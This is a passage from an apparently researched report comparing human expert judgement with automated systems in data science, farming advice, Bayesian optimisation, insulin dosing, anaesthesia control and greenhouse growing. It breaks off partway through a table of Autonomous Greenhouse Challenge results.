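*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much domain knowledge adds to modern AI. It describes a ten-day data science competition in October 2025, in which 29 teams, free to use any AI tools, worked on 17 prediction problems, including the shelf life of food and whether a patient was ready to leave hospital. The organisers later ran AI systems on the same problems without human help, and the best would have come ninth. According to Luo and colleagues, people contributed by working out why a model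 was failing, adding rules and measures from the field in question, and judging which model would predict well on new data.

The result shows that some people with AI can beat AI alone, but it is a poor guide to how often they will. The best AI entry scored 0.510 and the median team 0.156, although teams got zero for every problem they skipped. The organisers also designed the synthetic data so that generic methods would do badly. The AI agents had ten minutes per problem and used models that newer ones have since overtaken.

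### Soil tests and free choice in Mexico

Farming allows a more direct test of the value of local detail, because researchers can give some farmers advice about their own field and others advice based on an average. *Autonomy and Specificity in Agricultural Technology Adoption* (Corral, Giné and colleagues, 2020) reports such a trial with maize farmers in the Mexican state of Tlaxcala. The trial had 678 farmers, according to *Encouraging Technology Adoption in Agriculture through Recommendations and In-Kind Transfers*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials.

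Each farmer registered one hectare, and the team took soil samples from it. The researchers then randomly assigned each farmer to one of five groups. Everyone who received advice in 2015 also had help from agricultural advisers. Three groups received a grant of 2,000 pesos, about $150 at the time, to spend on supplies.

| Group | Fertiliser advice | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Plot advice, fixed grant | From the farmer's own soil | Recommended supplies only |
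| Area advice, fixed grant | From the average soil of neighbouring plots | Recommended supplies only |
| Area advice, free grant | From the average soil of neighbouring plots | Anything the dealer sold |
| Area advice, no grant | From the average soil of neighbouring plots | None |
| Control | None until the following year | None |

Local experience can mislead. Before the trial, the farmers used 77% more urea than the rate recommended from soil tests, and only 28% of the recommended potassium chloride. They knew their fields well, but potassium is hard to judge by eye, so they lacked information that outsiders could get from laboratory tests.

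Advice about a farmer's own plot surprisingly did no better than area advice on adoption, yields or profits, even though most of the variation in soil was between neighbouring plots. Differences between areas accounted for only 11% of the variation in nitrogen and about a fifth of the variation in phosphorus and potassium. Corral and colleagues point to cost as one complication, because plot advice was more expensive to follow. If one plot lacks 20 kilograms of a nutrient and its neighbour has 20 too many, neither farmer would buy fertiliser based on the area average, but the first would buy 20 kilograms based on plot advice.

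Another possible reason is that yields often change little near the best fertiliser rate, so a moderate error in the rate makes little difference. The trial may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit, with 678 farmers spread over five groups. UC Davis' policy brief *Fertilizer Recommendations and In-kind Subsidies Increase Uptake and Yields among Maize Farmers* reports that the cheaper village-level advice led to no significant loss of yield. That is a good reason to try village-level advice first, but it does not prove that plot-level detail is useless.

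Letting farmers choose how to spend the grant had a delayed effect. During the trial, farmers who could spend it on anything followed the advice as closely as those who had to buy the recommended supplies. Two years later, in 2017, the farmers who had been given a choice scored 0.55 standard deviations higher on use of the new practices than the fixed-grant farmers, and 1.08 higher than the control group. They were also more likely to remember the advice and had the most trust in the organisations that gave it. Corral and colleagues suggest that having a choice made farmers pay more attention.

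This suggests that letting people refuse automated advice doesn't necessarily lead them to ignore it. But the trial doesn't show that the farmers used their freedom to correct errors, since having a choice made no difference to yields or profits.

The package as a whole helped. In the 2020 paper, farmers with grants harvested about 12% to 17% more than the control group despite a drought, although their profits did not rise significantly. The abstract of a revised version, *Appropriate Technology Use and Autonomy*, makes a more modest claim about yields. It reports that farmers used less fertiliser without harvesting less, which cut greenhouse gas emissions by 14%. Advice without a grant had no significant effect on yields.

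Corral and colleagues also describe trials elsewhere in which good local data had mixed effects. In the Indian state of Bihar, a large programme gave farmers soil tests and fertiliser advice for their own plots, but their fertiliser use did not change. The researchers suspected that farmers had not understood the advice, did not trust it or could not afford to follow it. In western Kenya, similar information made farmers willing to pay more for fertiliser and manure, but the researchers did not measure harvests.

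### Letting an expert steer the search

In all these trials, the expert or farmer came in after someone had worked out a recommendation. An expert can also take part in the search for one. The method best suited to this is *Bayesian optimisation*, which looks for a good setting when testing each one is slow or expensive. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop with two main parts. A statistical model, usually a Gaussian process as in SafeOpt, predicts the result of each untried setting and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. A scoring rule then picks the next setting to try, favouring those whose predicted result is good or very uncertain.

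Savage and del Rio Chanona added a person to this loop in *Expert-guided Bayesian Optimisation for Human-in-the-loop Experimental Design of Known Systems* (2023). They assumed that people are better at choosing between a few distinct options than at naming an exact number.

1. Fit the model to all the results so far. For each setting *x*, it gives a prediction *μ*(*x*) and an uncertainty *σ*(*x*).
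2. Find the setting *x*\* with the highest score. In their tests, the score was *U*(*x*) = *μ*(*x*) + *κσ*(*x*), where *κ* sets how much the search favours the unknown. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would try *x*\* next.
3. Find a few alternatives that also score well but differ from *x*\* and from each other.
4. Show the expert all the options, with the predicted result and uncertainty of each, and let the expert pick one.
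5. Try that setting, measure the result, add it to the data and start again.

Step 3 involves a trade-off. If the computer considered only the scores, every alternative would be almost identical to *x*\*. If it considered only variety, it would offer bad settings from the far corners of the range. It therefore looks for sets of alternatives that do well on two quantities:

$$\sum_i U(x_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \det K$$

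The first quantity is the sum of the alternatives' scores. In the second, *K* is a table of the model's predicted similarity between the results of each pair of options, including *x*\*. For two options with similarity *ρ*, on a scale where identical settings have a similarity of 1, the determinant is 1 − *ρ*², which is 0 if the options are the same and 1 if they are unrelated. The computer offers the set at the "knee" of the trade-off, beyond which a small gain in one quantity would mean a large loss in the other.

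### A watering example

Suppose a lettuce grower wants to find the daily watering time that earns the most, and each trial takes a whole crop. After a few crops, the system offers three options. It scores each option by adding one unit of uncertainty to the prediction.

| Daily watering | Predicted profit per bed | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | €50 | €4 | 54 |
| 33 minutes | €46 | €7 | 53 |
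| 15 minutes | €44 | €8 | 52 |

On its own, the system would try 24 minutes. But the grower's agronomist knows that a layer of clay under the bed holds water, and picks 15. The crop earns €53. If random variation in a bed's profit is typically about €2, the model's estimate for 15 minutes rises from €44 to about €52.50, and its uncertainty falls from €8 to about €2. Estimates for nearby settings rise too, so the next set of options is likely to include more of them.

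An agronomist who knew nothing about the bed might have picked 33 minutes, and the crop might have earned €43. The model's estimate for 33 minutes would then fall to about €43, and the agronomist could still choose 24 minutes for the next crop. If 24 minutes would have earned the predicted €50, the uninformed choice would have cost €7 on one crop, but it would also have given the model data showing that heavy watering earns less.

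An uninformed expert does little damage, partly because all the options already score well, so even a random choice gives a reasonable trial. The expert's opinion also stays out of the model, which uses only the measured result. Some other methods ask the expert in advance where the best setting is likely to be and favour that area throughout the search, so a wrong belief can spoil many trials.

The same feature has a drawback, because the system never learns about the clay. If it pools data from several beds, it may water sandy beds less because 15 minutes worked well on clay. Someone who knows about the clay has to record it in a form the system can use.

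### How well steering works

Savage and del Rio Chanona first tested their method on 50 artificial problems, where it offered simulated experts four options each time. An expert who always picked the best option found good settings faster than ordinary Bayesian optimisation, especially early on. An expert who picked at random did about as well as the ordinary method, and one who always picked the worst option did worse.

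In a follow-up paper, *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems*, Savage and del Rio Chanona (2024) found that on two-variable problems with no measurement noise, a simulated expert had to be right 75% of the time to beat the ordinary method. With noise equal to 5% of the range of results, choosing at random matched the ordinary method, and with 10% it did better, probably because the varied options make the search explore more widely. A gain from adding a person therefore does not prove that the person knew anything. To show that the person's knowledge helped, a trial would need a comparison group in which a computer picks among the options at random.

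The 2024 study also had six real participants, all postgraduate students in chemical engineering. In simulations, they designed a coiled tube reactor and controlled the light and nitrogen for a microbe that produces a blue pigment. On average, they did better than the ordinary method on both tasks. However, much of the gain in the microbe task came before the search began, when participants could suggest up to eight starting points. Simple ideas, such as keeping the light constant or raising it steadily, worked better than random starts. In the reactor task, their lead shrank as the trials went on. Savage and del Rio Chanona cite an earlier study of semiconductor manufacturing in which experts similarly helped at first but could hold the search back later.

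The participants' comments revealed a gap in the design. One wished for a way to reject all the options, and another picked a setting that looked bad just to stop the system from offering it again. Someone who knows about a broken leg also needs a way to reject all the options, because every one of them may be wrong that day. The method allows experts to enter a setting of their own, but the researchers turned this off for the test.

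A bad trial also matters more on a farm or in a clinic than in a simulation, where a poor choice wastes only one run. A poor dose harms a patient, even if the model learns from it. The method has no safety limits of its own, so every option would first have to pass a safety check like the ones SafeOpt or a backup controller provides.

### Rules that experts check in advance

Experts can also correct general rules once, before the search starts. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) tested this approach in *What Should an LLM Know?*, mostly on software configuration problems such as database settings. None of the problems involved treating patients or running a farm.

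A language model first proposed up to ten claims about how the settings affect the results. A specialist marked each claim as valid, needing change, invalid or unsure, and then answered short follow-up questions by email. The researchers fixed the resulting rules, and the language model used them to suggest four starting configurations. An ordinary optimiser chose the rest, for a total of 24 measured configurations. Nine specialists took part, covering eight datasets.

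Over 20 runs on each dataset, the expert-reviewed method and EZR, a simple optimiser that uses neither an expert nor a language model, were each in the statistically best group on seven of the eight datasets. The expert-reviewed method had a better median result than EZR on seven datasets and tied on the eighth, but some of the differences were small. On a simulation of flight software projects with 23 settings, the median shortfall from the ideal was 0.114 with expert rules and 0.123 with EZR. The gap was larger on a project-planning simulation, at 0.124 against 0.155.

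It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the experts' review and how much to the language model's original claims, because none of the comparison methods used the same claims without the experts' corrections. The experts accepted 47 of the 61 claims unchanged, modified 8, rejected 1 and were unsure about 5. The rejected claim recommended keeping one of a database's crash protections on after switching off another, which the specialist considered pointless.

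In a fully automatic version, the language model wrote its own rules and checked each suggested configuration against them. This version was in the best group on 44 of 49 datasets. When the model wrote rules but did not check its suggestions, it was in the best group on 36, the same as with no rules. On the eight expert datasets, though, the self-checking version was in the best group on only five, because occasional bad runs lowered its average on some of them. The human-reviewed rules seem to have prevented many of those bad runs, which someone making high-stakes decisions would value more than a slightly better median.

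### What to write down and what to ask on the day

Reviewed rules work for facts that change slowly, such as a field's slope, a patient's allergy or a village's turn to draw water from the canal. Someone can enter these once as data, a limit or a rule. In a laboratory example from Yu and colleagues, the search for new antibodies stays close to ones that scientists already know how to develop. Phone tools for farmers also collect or prepare such knowledge. Growers using RiceAdvice, an app from the Africa Rice Center, answer questions about their field before they receive a proposed fertiliser plan, and the chatbot Farmer.Chat draws its answers from a library of farming advice that people compiled beforehand.

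Other facts arise only on the day, such as a patient vomiting since breakfast or a neighbour damming a ditch. Designers can add an input for each type of event they foresee, such as the meal entry on an insulin pump, but they cannot cover everything that might happen. The person on the spot therefore also needs a way to reject all the options, give a reason in plain words or stop the machine.

Some know-how fits neither group because experts cannot put it into words. An experienced grower may see that a plant looks wrong without being able to say why. A system can draw on this skill by offering a few distinct options, since the grower only has to recognise the best one. Experts relying on this kind of judgement are also most likely to see exceptions that aren't real, so it makes sense to record their hunches and compare them with the results.

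A system cannot reliably detect when it lacks a fact of this sort. Meehl's formula gives the professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema with or without the broken leg, and a program that never receives a patient's latest kidney test will renew a prescription with the same confidence as before. If the system refers cases to an expert only when its estimates are uncertain, it will miss cases like these.

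A qualified reviewer won't necessarily catch missing facts either. A specialist in a distant office who looks at the same data as the system may have better judgement, but has no local knowledge to add. A radiologist who knows why the patient came in has some, and so does a farmer who walked the field that morning. Often the person who knows the missing fact is the patient, a relative or a farm worker, who may not be qualified to choose the dose or the fertiliser. In such cases, an expert's approval protects against missing facts only if someone tells the expert about them before the decision takes effect.

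## Automatic dosing of insulin and anaesthetics

Insulin pumps adjust the dose too often for an expert to approve each change, and anaesthetists have tested similar automatic controllers in operating theatres. Both fields therefore have evidence from real patients on how well dosing works when nobody approves each dose.

### How a pump works out a dose

Control-IQ+ is the current version of the pump algorithm whose thresholds Breton and Kovatchev described. Innolitics (2025), which summarises US device clearances, lists its inputs as sensor readings and the user's entries about carbohydrate, exercise and sleep. Like the earlier version, most systems of this kind read the sensor, forecast glucose and deliver a dose within set limits. They reduce or stop insulin if the forecast is too low, and switch to a preset programme if the sensor signal disappears.

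The dose calculation has to cope with two delays. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid under the skin, so its reading trails the blood by several minutes when glucose is changing fast. Insulin from earlier doses also keeps working for hours, and clinicians call the part that is still active *insulin on board*. With an allowance for it, the calculation resembles the sum that many people with diabetes do before a meal:

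$$\text{dose}=\frac{C}{R}+\frac{G-G^{*}}{S}-I$$

Here *C* is the number of grams of carbohydrate in the meal, and *R* is the number of grams that one unit of insulin covers. *G* is the glucose level, *G*\* is the target and *S* is the fall in glucose that one unit causes. *I* is the insulin on board. Controllers that forecast glucose usually account for *I* within the forecast instead of subtracting it at the end.

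Suppose someone has a glucose level of 230 mg/dL, a target of 110 and an *S* of 40, and is not about to eat. The first two terms give a dose of 3 units. But this person took 4 units two hours ago, and half of that is still working, so the right dose is 1 unit. Giving all 3 would leave 5 units active, enough to lower glucose by 200, to 30 mg/dL, a level at which a person can lose consciousness.

*R* and *S* differ between people and change as a child grows or habits shift. Some systems estimate them automatically, but on many pumps a specialist sets and revises them every few weeks or months. The specialist therefore influences every dose without seeing the individual doses.

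### Meals and the fully closed loop

In a *hybrid* closed loop, the pump adjusts background insulin by itself, but the user must announce meals. A *fully closed* loop works without these announcements. Meals are hard to handle automatically because food can raise glucose within minutes, while injected insulin takes much longer to reach its full effect.

*Fully closed-loop control with ultra-rapid versus standard insulin lispro* (2025) measured glucose control after a missed meal dose. Adults with type 1 diabetes ate a standard meal while a CamAPS FX system controlled their insulin with no meal dose. Over eight hours, the 17 participants with usable data spent 40% of the time in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL with standard insulin and 49% with a faster insulin, though the difference could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.072). Low glucose was rare with both, so the missed dose mainly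 caused high glucose, which does most of its damage over years.

The bionic pancreas needs less user input than an ordinary hybrid system. According to *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022), it needs only the user's body weight to start and then determines every dose itself. Users announce meals but do not count carbohydrates. The 13-week trial assigned 219 people aged 6 to 79 to the device and 107 to standard care (any method of taking insulin, plus a glucose sensor). The University of Washington's *Study: 'Bionic pancreas' improves type 1 diabetes control* reports that the device group spent 11 percentage points more time in range, or over two and a half hours a day.

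The safety result is less clear. HealthDay (2022) reports 17.7 severe low-glucose events, in which a person needs someone else's help, per 100 participant-years with the device and 10.8 with standard care. In a trial this short, those rates amount to about ten events with the device and three with standard care. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few events, the trial cannot rule out a real increase.

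Several newer trials tested systems without any meal announcements. Isaacs reports the first human trial of MiniMed Vivera, in which 24 adults announced every meal for three weeks, then none for three weeks, then only when they wished. Lal and colleagues describe a camp where teenagers used open-source software with and without meal entries. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews seven randomised trials, including a pilot of AIDANET, a controller that runs on a very small neural network.

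People with type 2 diabetes, who often still make some insulin, have taken part in longer trials. In *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes*, Daly, Boughton and colleagues (2023) compared the CamAPS HX system with participants' usual insulin. The 2026 review *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* gives the results of an earlier trial of the same system in patients on dialysis.

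| System | Participants | Time without meal entries | Time in range without meal entries | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed Vivera (Isaacs) | 24 adults, type 1 | 3 weeks | 73.8% | 82.3% with all meals announced |
| Open-source AAPS (Lal and colleagues) | 16 adolescents, type 1 | 3 days | About 80–83% | About the same with meals entered |
| AIDANET (Rodrigues and colleagues) | 6 adults, type 1 | Up to 1 week | 67.7% | 70.5% with a simplified meal dose |
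| CamAPS HX (Daly and colleagues) | 26 adults, type 2 | 8 weeks | 66.3% | 32.3% on usual insulin |
| CamAPS HX (*Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*) | 26 adults, type 2, on dialysis | 20 days | 52.8% | 37.7% on usual insulin |

In the Vivera trial, participants spent about two hours less per day in the target glucose range when they did not announce meals. Time below 54 mg/dL, a dangerously low level, stayed at 0.2% to 0.3% in every phase. However, the participants already had well-controlled diabetes and had averaged about 83% of their time in range on an existing hybrid pump. People who struggle to announce meals might benefit more from a system that does not require this, but the trial did not include them.

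Daly and colleagues found a much larger benefit, with no severe hypoglycaemia in either period. Part of that benefit may have come from seeing the sensor's glucose readings, which participants could not do during the comparison period. A larger trial, COYOTE, should help to separate the effect of the sensor from that of automatic dosing. Its protocol, *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery*, describes a plan to randomise 244 adults with type 2 diabetes to 26 weeks of either CamAPS HX or standard insulin with a working sensor.

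Hybrid and fully closed systems also perform well in pooled trials of type 2 diabetes. *Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) combined ten randomised trials with 786 participants and found a gain of 22 percentage points in time in range. In October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the twiist system for adults with type 2 diabetes who use insulin. Isaacs reports that time in range among 307 users rose from 57% to 73% over 13 weeks, with no episodes of severe low blood sugar.

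The October 2026 consensus framework sets a harder test for fully closed systems, with a tighter range of 70 to 140 mg/dL. Isaacs gives the minimum time in that range as 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the class of system. Time below 54 mg/dL must stay under 1%. The framework also requires evidence on users' distress and quality of life, so that a device cannot qualify on the results of a few highly motivated people on low-carbohydrate diets.

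### When the equipment fails

Many of the problems in these trials came from the hardware. NIH's *Bionic pancreas improves type 1 diabetes management* reports that the most frequent adverse event in the device group was high glucose caused by faults in pump equipment. *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association* summarises an extension of that trial, in which an infusion set (the thin tube and needle that carry insulin into the body) failed and a child then developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids from lack of insulin. Daly and colleagues recorded four pump faults, one sensor fault and one phone fault. None of these harmed anyone, but one participant needed hospital treatment for an abscess where the tube entered the skin.

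A blocked tube in an insulin pump is hard for the dosing algorithm to handle. As glucose rises, the algorithm increases the dose, but the insulin never reaches the body. The algorithm still counts that insulin as active in the body and may therefore withhold further doses. To fix the problem, a person must replace the tube.

A faulty sensor can be worse because the controller acts on its readings. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors could read falsely low for long periods, and reported seven deaths possibly linked to the fault. A closed-loop system that receives a false low reading will withhold insulin the user needs.

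Switching the loop off also has risks. *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy* reports that the only severe low in blood glucose during the dialysis trial's closed-loop period happened when the loop had been off for at least 24 hours. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* followed users of Loop, a free program that people install themselves, and confirmed 51 severe lows in six months, one of which it attributed to Loop. The rate was 18.7 per 100 person-years, compared with 181 in the three months before the study. That fall probably exaggerates the benefit, because the earlier figure relied on participants' own reports and some may have joined after an unusually bad spell.

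### ADVICE4U: specialists against software

These trials mostly compare a machine with ordinary care, in which patients work out many of their own doses. ADVICE4U, which Nimri and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2020, compared a machine with specialists in revising the pump settings, including *R*, *S* and the background rate.

The software, DreaMed Advisor Pro, analyses records from the pump and the glucose sensor and recommends new settings. The trial randomised 108 people aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes. Software guided the adjustments for half of them and physicians at specialist academic centres did so for the other half, every three weeks for six months. Healio's *AI-based decision support tool optimizes insulin use for youths* (2020) and an announcement from the trial's investigators, NextDREAM Consortium's *Nature Medicine publishes results reporting equal clinical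 outcome* (2020), give these results:

| Outcome | Software | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 50.2% | 51.6% |
| Readings below 54 mg/dL | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Change in HbA1c (95% confidence interval) | −0.32 points (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.19 points (−0.49 to 0.11) |
| Severe diabetes-related events | 0 | 3 |

HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. The three severe events were two episodes of severely low blood glucose and one case of ketoacidosis.

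The investigators concluded that the software was *non-inferior* on time in range and on very low readings. For a conclusion of this kind, researchers choose a margin *δ* before the trial, which is the largest loss they would accept. They then check whether the data rule out a loss that large. If *d* is the software's result minus the physicians', and a higher result is better, the software is non-inferior when

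$$\text{lower end of the confidence interval for } d > -\delta$$

The *p*-value for time in range, below one in ten million, is strong evidence that the software was not worse by as much as the margin, but it does not show that the two were equal. The observed shortfall of 1.4 percentage points is about 20 minutes a day.

The three severe events are weak evidence that the software was safer. If each event was equally likely in either group, all three would occur in the physicians' group one time in eight.

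ADVICE4U shows that a program can choose settings about as well as leading specialists for young people like those in the trial. Specialists who see the same pump data often recommend different changes, so there was no single expert answer to compare with the software's. The trial excluded some of the people most at risk. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of the Dreamed Advisor Pro for Automated Insulin Pump Setting Adjustments* lists an episode of severe low blood sugar in the previous six months among the reasons for exclusion.

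A bigger weakness is that no group kept its old settings. Both groups spent only about half their time in range, well short of the usual goal of 70%, and the physicians' group had no clear fall in HbA1c. The trial therefore does not show how much either kind of adjustment helped. The study's funding also passed through the software's maker, although sensor readings are harder to bias than a doctor's impression.

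The trial also did not test whether the software needs a reviewer, because physicians took part in the software group too. Of these physicians, 85% wanted to keep using the program. Innolitics notes that in the version the FDA cleared, a physician can approve, reject or change each recommendation. A proper test would compare the software alone with the software plus a physician.

A later study came closer to full autonomy. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Advisor Pro Direct Study* describes a three-month trial that would randomise 100 patients, half to standard care and half to software recommendations sent straight to the patient. A technician would check each software-group patient's data against safety criteria and pass the case to a physician only if one of the criteria applied. The registry lists the study as terminated.

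### Automated titration since ADVICE4U

*Titration* means adjusting a dose step by step towards a target. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025) also compared a system with specialists, this time in Chinese hospitals, where 149 adults with type 2 diabetes received doses based on either a machine-learning system or the judgement of senior endocrinologists. Rodrigues and colleagues report that over five days the system's patients had their glucose in the target range 76.4% of the time, compared with 73.6% for the endocrinologists' patients. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points, so the system's patients might plausibly have spent up to 39 fewer minutes a day in range.

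In that trial, doctors reviewed the system's advice and adopted 98.9% of it. Because they changed or rejected so little, the result is probably close to what the system would have achieved alone. But the trial does not show whether those few changes prevented serious harm.

How often a dose is adjusted may matter as much as how cleverly. In another trial in the same review, adults with type 2 diabetes reported their fasting glucose to a voice assistant, which changed their insulin dose using rules that clinicians had approved. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, while most patients under standard care had not reached it after 56 days. The assistant adjusted each patient's dose 7.3 times on average, compared with 1.6 times for clinicians. The trial was small and lasted eight weeks, but it suggests that waiting for an appointment can be worse for patients than following simple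 rules without one.

Two other systems in the review advised people with type 1 diabetes on meal doses and did no better than a standard calculator. Users of one system accepted 78.7% of its recommendations, compared with 93.5% for the standard calculator. Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that advice works less reliably when it depends on the user's acceptance. This pattern is suggestive at best, because the voice assistant was compared with a weaker alternative. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* (2025) also reports a counterexample from a 12-week trial of 84 adults who injected their insulin. Weekly advice from an app lowered HbA1c by 0.40 percentage points more than a fixed calculator did, with no severe low blood sugar.

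The evidence for language models is weaker. Murphy, Allshouse and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Action*, entered the records of 60 patients with diabetes in pregnancy into ChatGPT. Its starting insulin doses averaged 13.3 units a day more than those the clinicians had prescribed. Nobody took ChatGPT's doses, so the study does not show which were better, but a first dose that is too large is riskier than one that is too small.

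In *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote questions from imaginary parents whose child had type 1 diabetes and a high glucose reading, and counted how often a model advised an immediate insulin dose without an adequate warning about insulin already working in the child's body. The rate ranged from 34% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for the ChatGPT chat interface. Such failures were very rare when the question mentioned a recent dose or meal. An insulin pump doesn't need this reminder because it keeps a record of the insulin it delivers, but a chatbot depends on the parent to provide the information.

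Some researchers put a language model inside a conventional controller. In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026), the model proposes a dose and explains it, and a fixed program checks the dose against the patient's maximum and against limits on insulin on board and the speed of glucose change. The explanation does not count as evidence that the dose is safe. *DiabAgent* (2026) applies a language-model agent to the same task and argues for judging such agents by the resulting glucose levels over time, since most tests of medical agents assess only their answers or their handling of records.

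### Closed-loop anaesthesia

Propofol, a drug that makes patients unconscious, suits automatic control because it acts within a minute or so and wears off quickly. The usual measure of its effect is the *bispectral index* (BIS), which a monitor calculates from electrical activity at the forehead. The index runs from 0 (no detectable brain activity) to 100 (fully awake), and anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60 during surgery.

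*Robotic Anesthesia* (2011) explains how one controller, CLADS, sets the propofol infusion rate from the gap between the BIS and a target of 50 and from the time since the infusion began. The controller also allows for two delays, one while the monitor averages its signal and one before a new infusion rate has its full effect. Otherwise it would keep adding propofol while the last increase was still taking effect, much like an insulin pump that did not account for insulin on board.

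In most randomised trials, such controllers have held the BIS closer to its target than anaesthetists did by hand. Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, randomised 180 surgical patients at three centres. They scored control by adding the typical distance from the target to the size of the swings and dividing the sum by the share of time in the desired range. The closed loop had the lower score, which meant better control. *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection* reports that, in a trial with 242 patients, CLADS also kept the BIS within 10 points of the target for longer than manual control did.

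Trials in children had similar results. The 2024 multicentre trial *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index-guided closed-loop infusion of propofol for preschool children* describes an earlier study of 42 patients aged 7 to 14, in which the closed loop kept BIS values between 40 and 60 for longer. In a trial of 40 children having heart surgery, the two methods gave similar BIS values, but the closed loop used less propofol.

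The trials mostly measured how closely the controller kept to its BIS target. Patients care more about not waking during the operation and recovering well afterwards, and waking is so rare that a trial of 242 people would hardly ever include a case.

The BIS also covers only one part of an anaesthetist's work. It does not show a blocked airway, sudden bleeding or an allergic reaction, and changing the propofol rate would not treat any of them. *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* (Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues, 2023) compares anaesthesiologists with a system that also controls a painkiller and a muscle relaxant. But someone still has to place a breathing tube or give blood, and a patient who stops breathing may have only minutes. The anaesthetist therefore stays in the room mainly to deal with events that the automated system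 does not handle.

### Sedasys

Johnson & Johnson tried to sell Sedasys, a machine that gave propofol and monitored vital signs without needing an anaesthetist in the room. A doctor or nurse without specialist anaesthetic training looked after the patient instead. An FDA advisory panel supported the machine in 2009, but the agency at first refused to approve it, according to AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*.

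The FDA approved the machine in May 2013 only for minimal to moderate sedation of healthy or mildly ill adults during colonoscopy or examination of the upper gut (FDA, 2013). These patients normally keep breathing on their own, and the doctor can usually stop the procedure if something goes wrong.

Johnson & Johnson withdrew Sedasys in 2016, less than a year into a limited rollout, according to AORN's *The Sinking of Sedasys*. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) attributes the withdrawal to poor sales, and links the slow uptake partly to a campaign by the American Society of Anesthesiologists. The article puts the cost of sedation at $150 to $200 per procedure with the machine, compared with $2,000 with an anaesthesia professional. The company said it wanted to invest in faster-growing products, as quoted in AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia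 System*.

SEDASYS had also been recalled in 2015, in the FDA's most serious class. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* says that disinfectants not allowed by the instructions had damaged the control unit's plastic. This was a hazard, but it was unrelated to how the machine chose doses. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence that automatic sedation was unsafe, and the short rollout provided too little experience to show that it was safe in routine use.

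### Conditions that make these loops workable

Insulin pumps and propofol controllers have several advantages over the AI Clinician, which recommended fluids and vasopressors for sepsis.

| | Insulin pump | Propofol controller | AI Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| New measurement | About every 5 minutes | Every few seconds | Summary every 4 hours |
| Result that guides the system | Glucose over the next few hours | BIS within minutes | Survival after 90 days |
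| Action | More or less insulin | More or less propofol | Fluid and vasopressor doses |
| Agreed safe limits | Glucose range, dose caps | BIS range, maximum rate | Experts disagree |
| Fallback | Preset programme, then the user | Anaesthetist in the room | Doctor's own decision |

Frequent measurement, quick feedback and dose limits work together. Suppose a pump can give at most *u* units an hour more than the user needs, and that an error lasts *τ* hours before the system or the user corrects it. The unwanted fall in glucose is then at most about

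$$S\,u\,\tau$$

With an *S* of 40 and an excess of 2 units an hour, an error that lasts half an hour lowers glucose by about 40 mg/dL, which a snack can usually correct. If a faulty sensor hides the same error for four hours, the excess is 8 units, which is enough to kill. Frequent readings therefore protect the user only if they are roughly correct, and a cap on the dose that is safe for half an hour may be far too high for a whole night.

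A system with a narrow set of actions is simpler to limit and test. An engineer can simulate raising and lowering the dose of one drug across thousands of virtual days, but this is much harder when the system can also choose between drugs, order tests or stop treatment.

Whether a fallback is safe depends on the situation as well as the machine. Stopping propofol is a reasonable response to trouble during a colonoscopy but would be disastrous during open-heart surgery. A pump can stop insulin for an hour to prevent low blood sugar, but a user with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis after many hours without insulin. The preset programme avoids that danger for a while, as long as the tube is working and someone responds to the alarm.

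The settings in ADVICE4U change every three weeks. That is too slow for a loop of this kind to correct mistakes within minutes, but it gives a physician ample time to review each new setting before it takes effect.

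## Autonomous greenhouses, irrigation and field machines

Running a greenhouse involves both fast and slow decisions. Heating and vents need adjusting every few minutes, much like an insulin dose. Decisions about pruning, plant spacing and the harvest date come up much less often, so a grower has time to check them. Since 2018, Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands has tested algorithms on both kinds of decision in the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge competition. The dwarf tomato contest described earlier was its fourth edition.

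In each of the first four editions, five visiting teams had a 96-square-metre compartment each at a research station in Bleiswijk, in the Netherlands. A sixth, identical compartment served as the reference. Net profit was the main measure of success. The crop and how much people could intervene after planting changed with each edition.

| Edition | Human involvement during the crop | Best team's net profit | Reference's net profit | Teams ahead of the reference |
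|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, cucumber | Teams worked remotely alongside their algorithms | €24.78 per m² | €21.18 (growers) | 1 of 5 |
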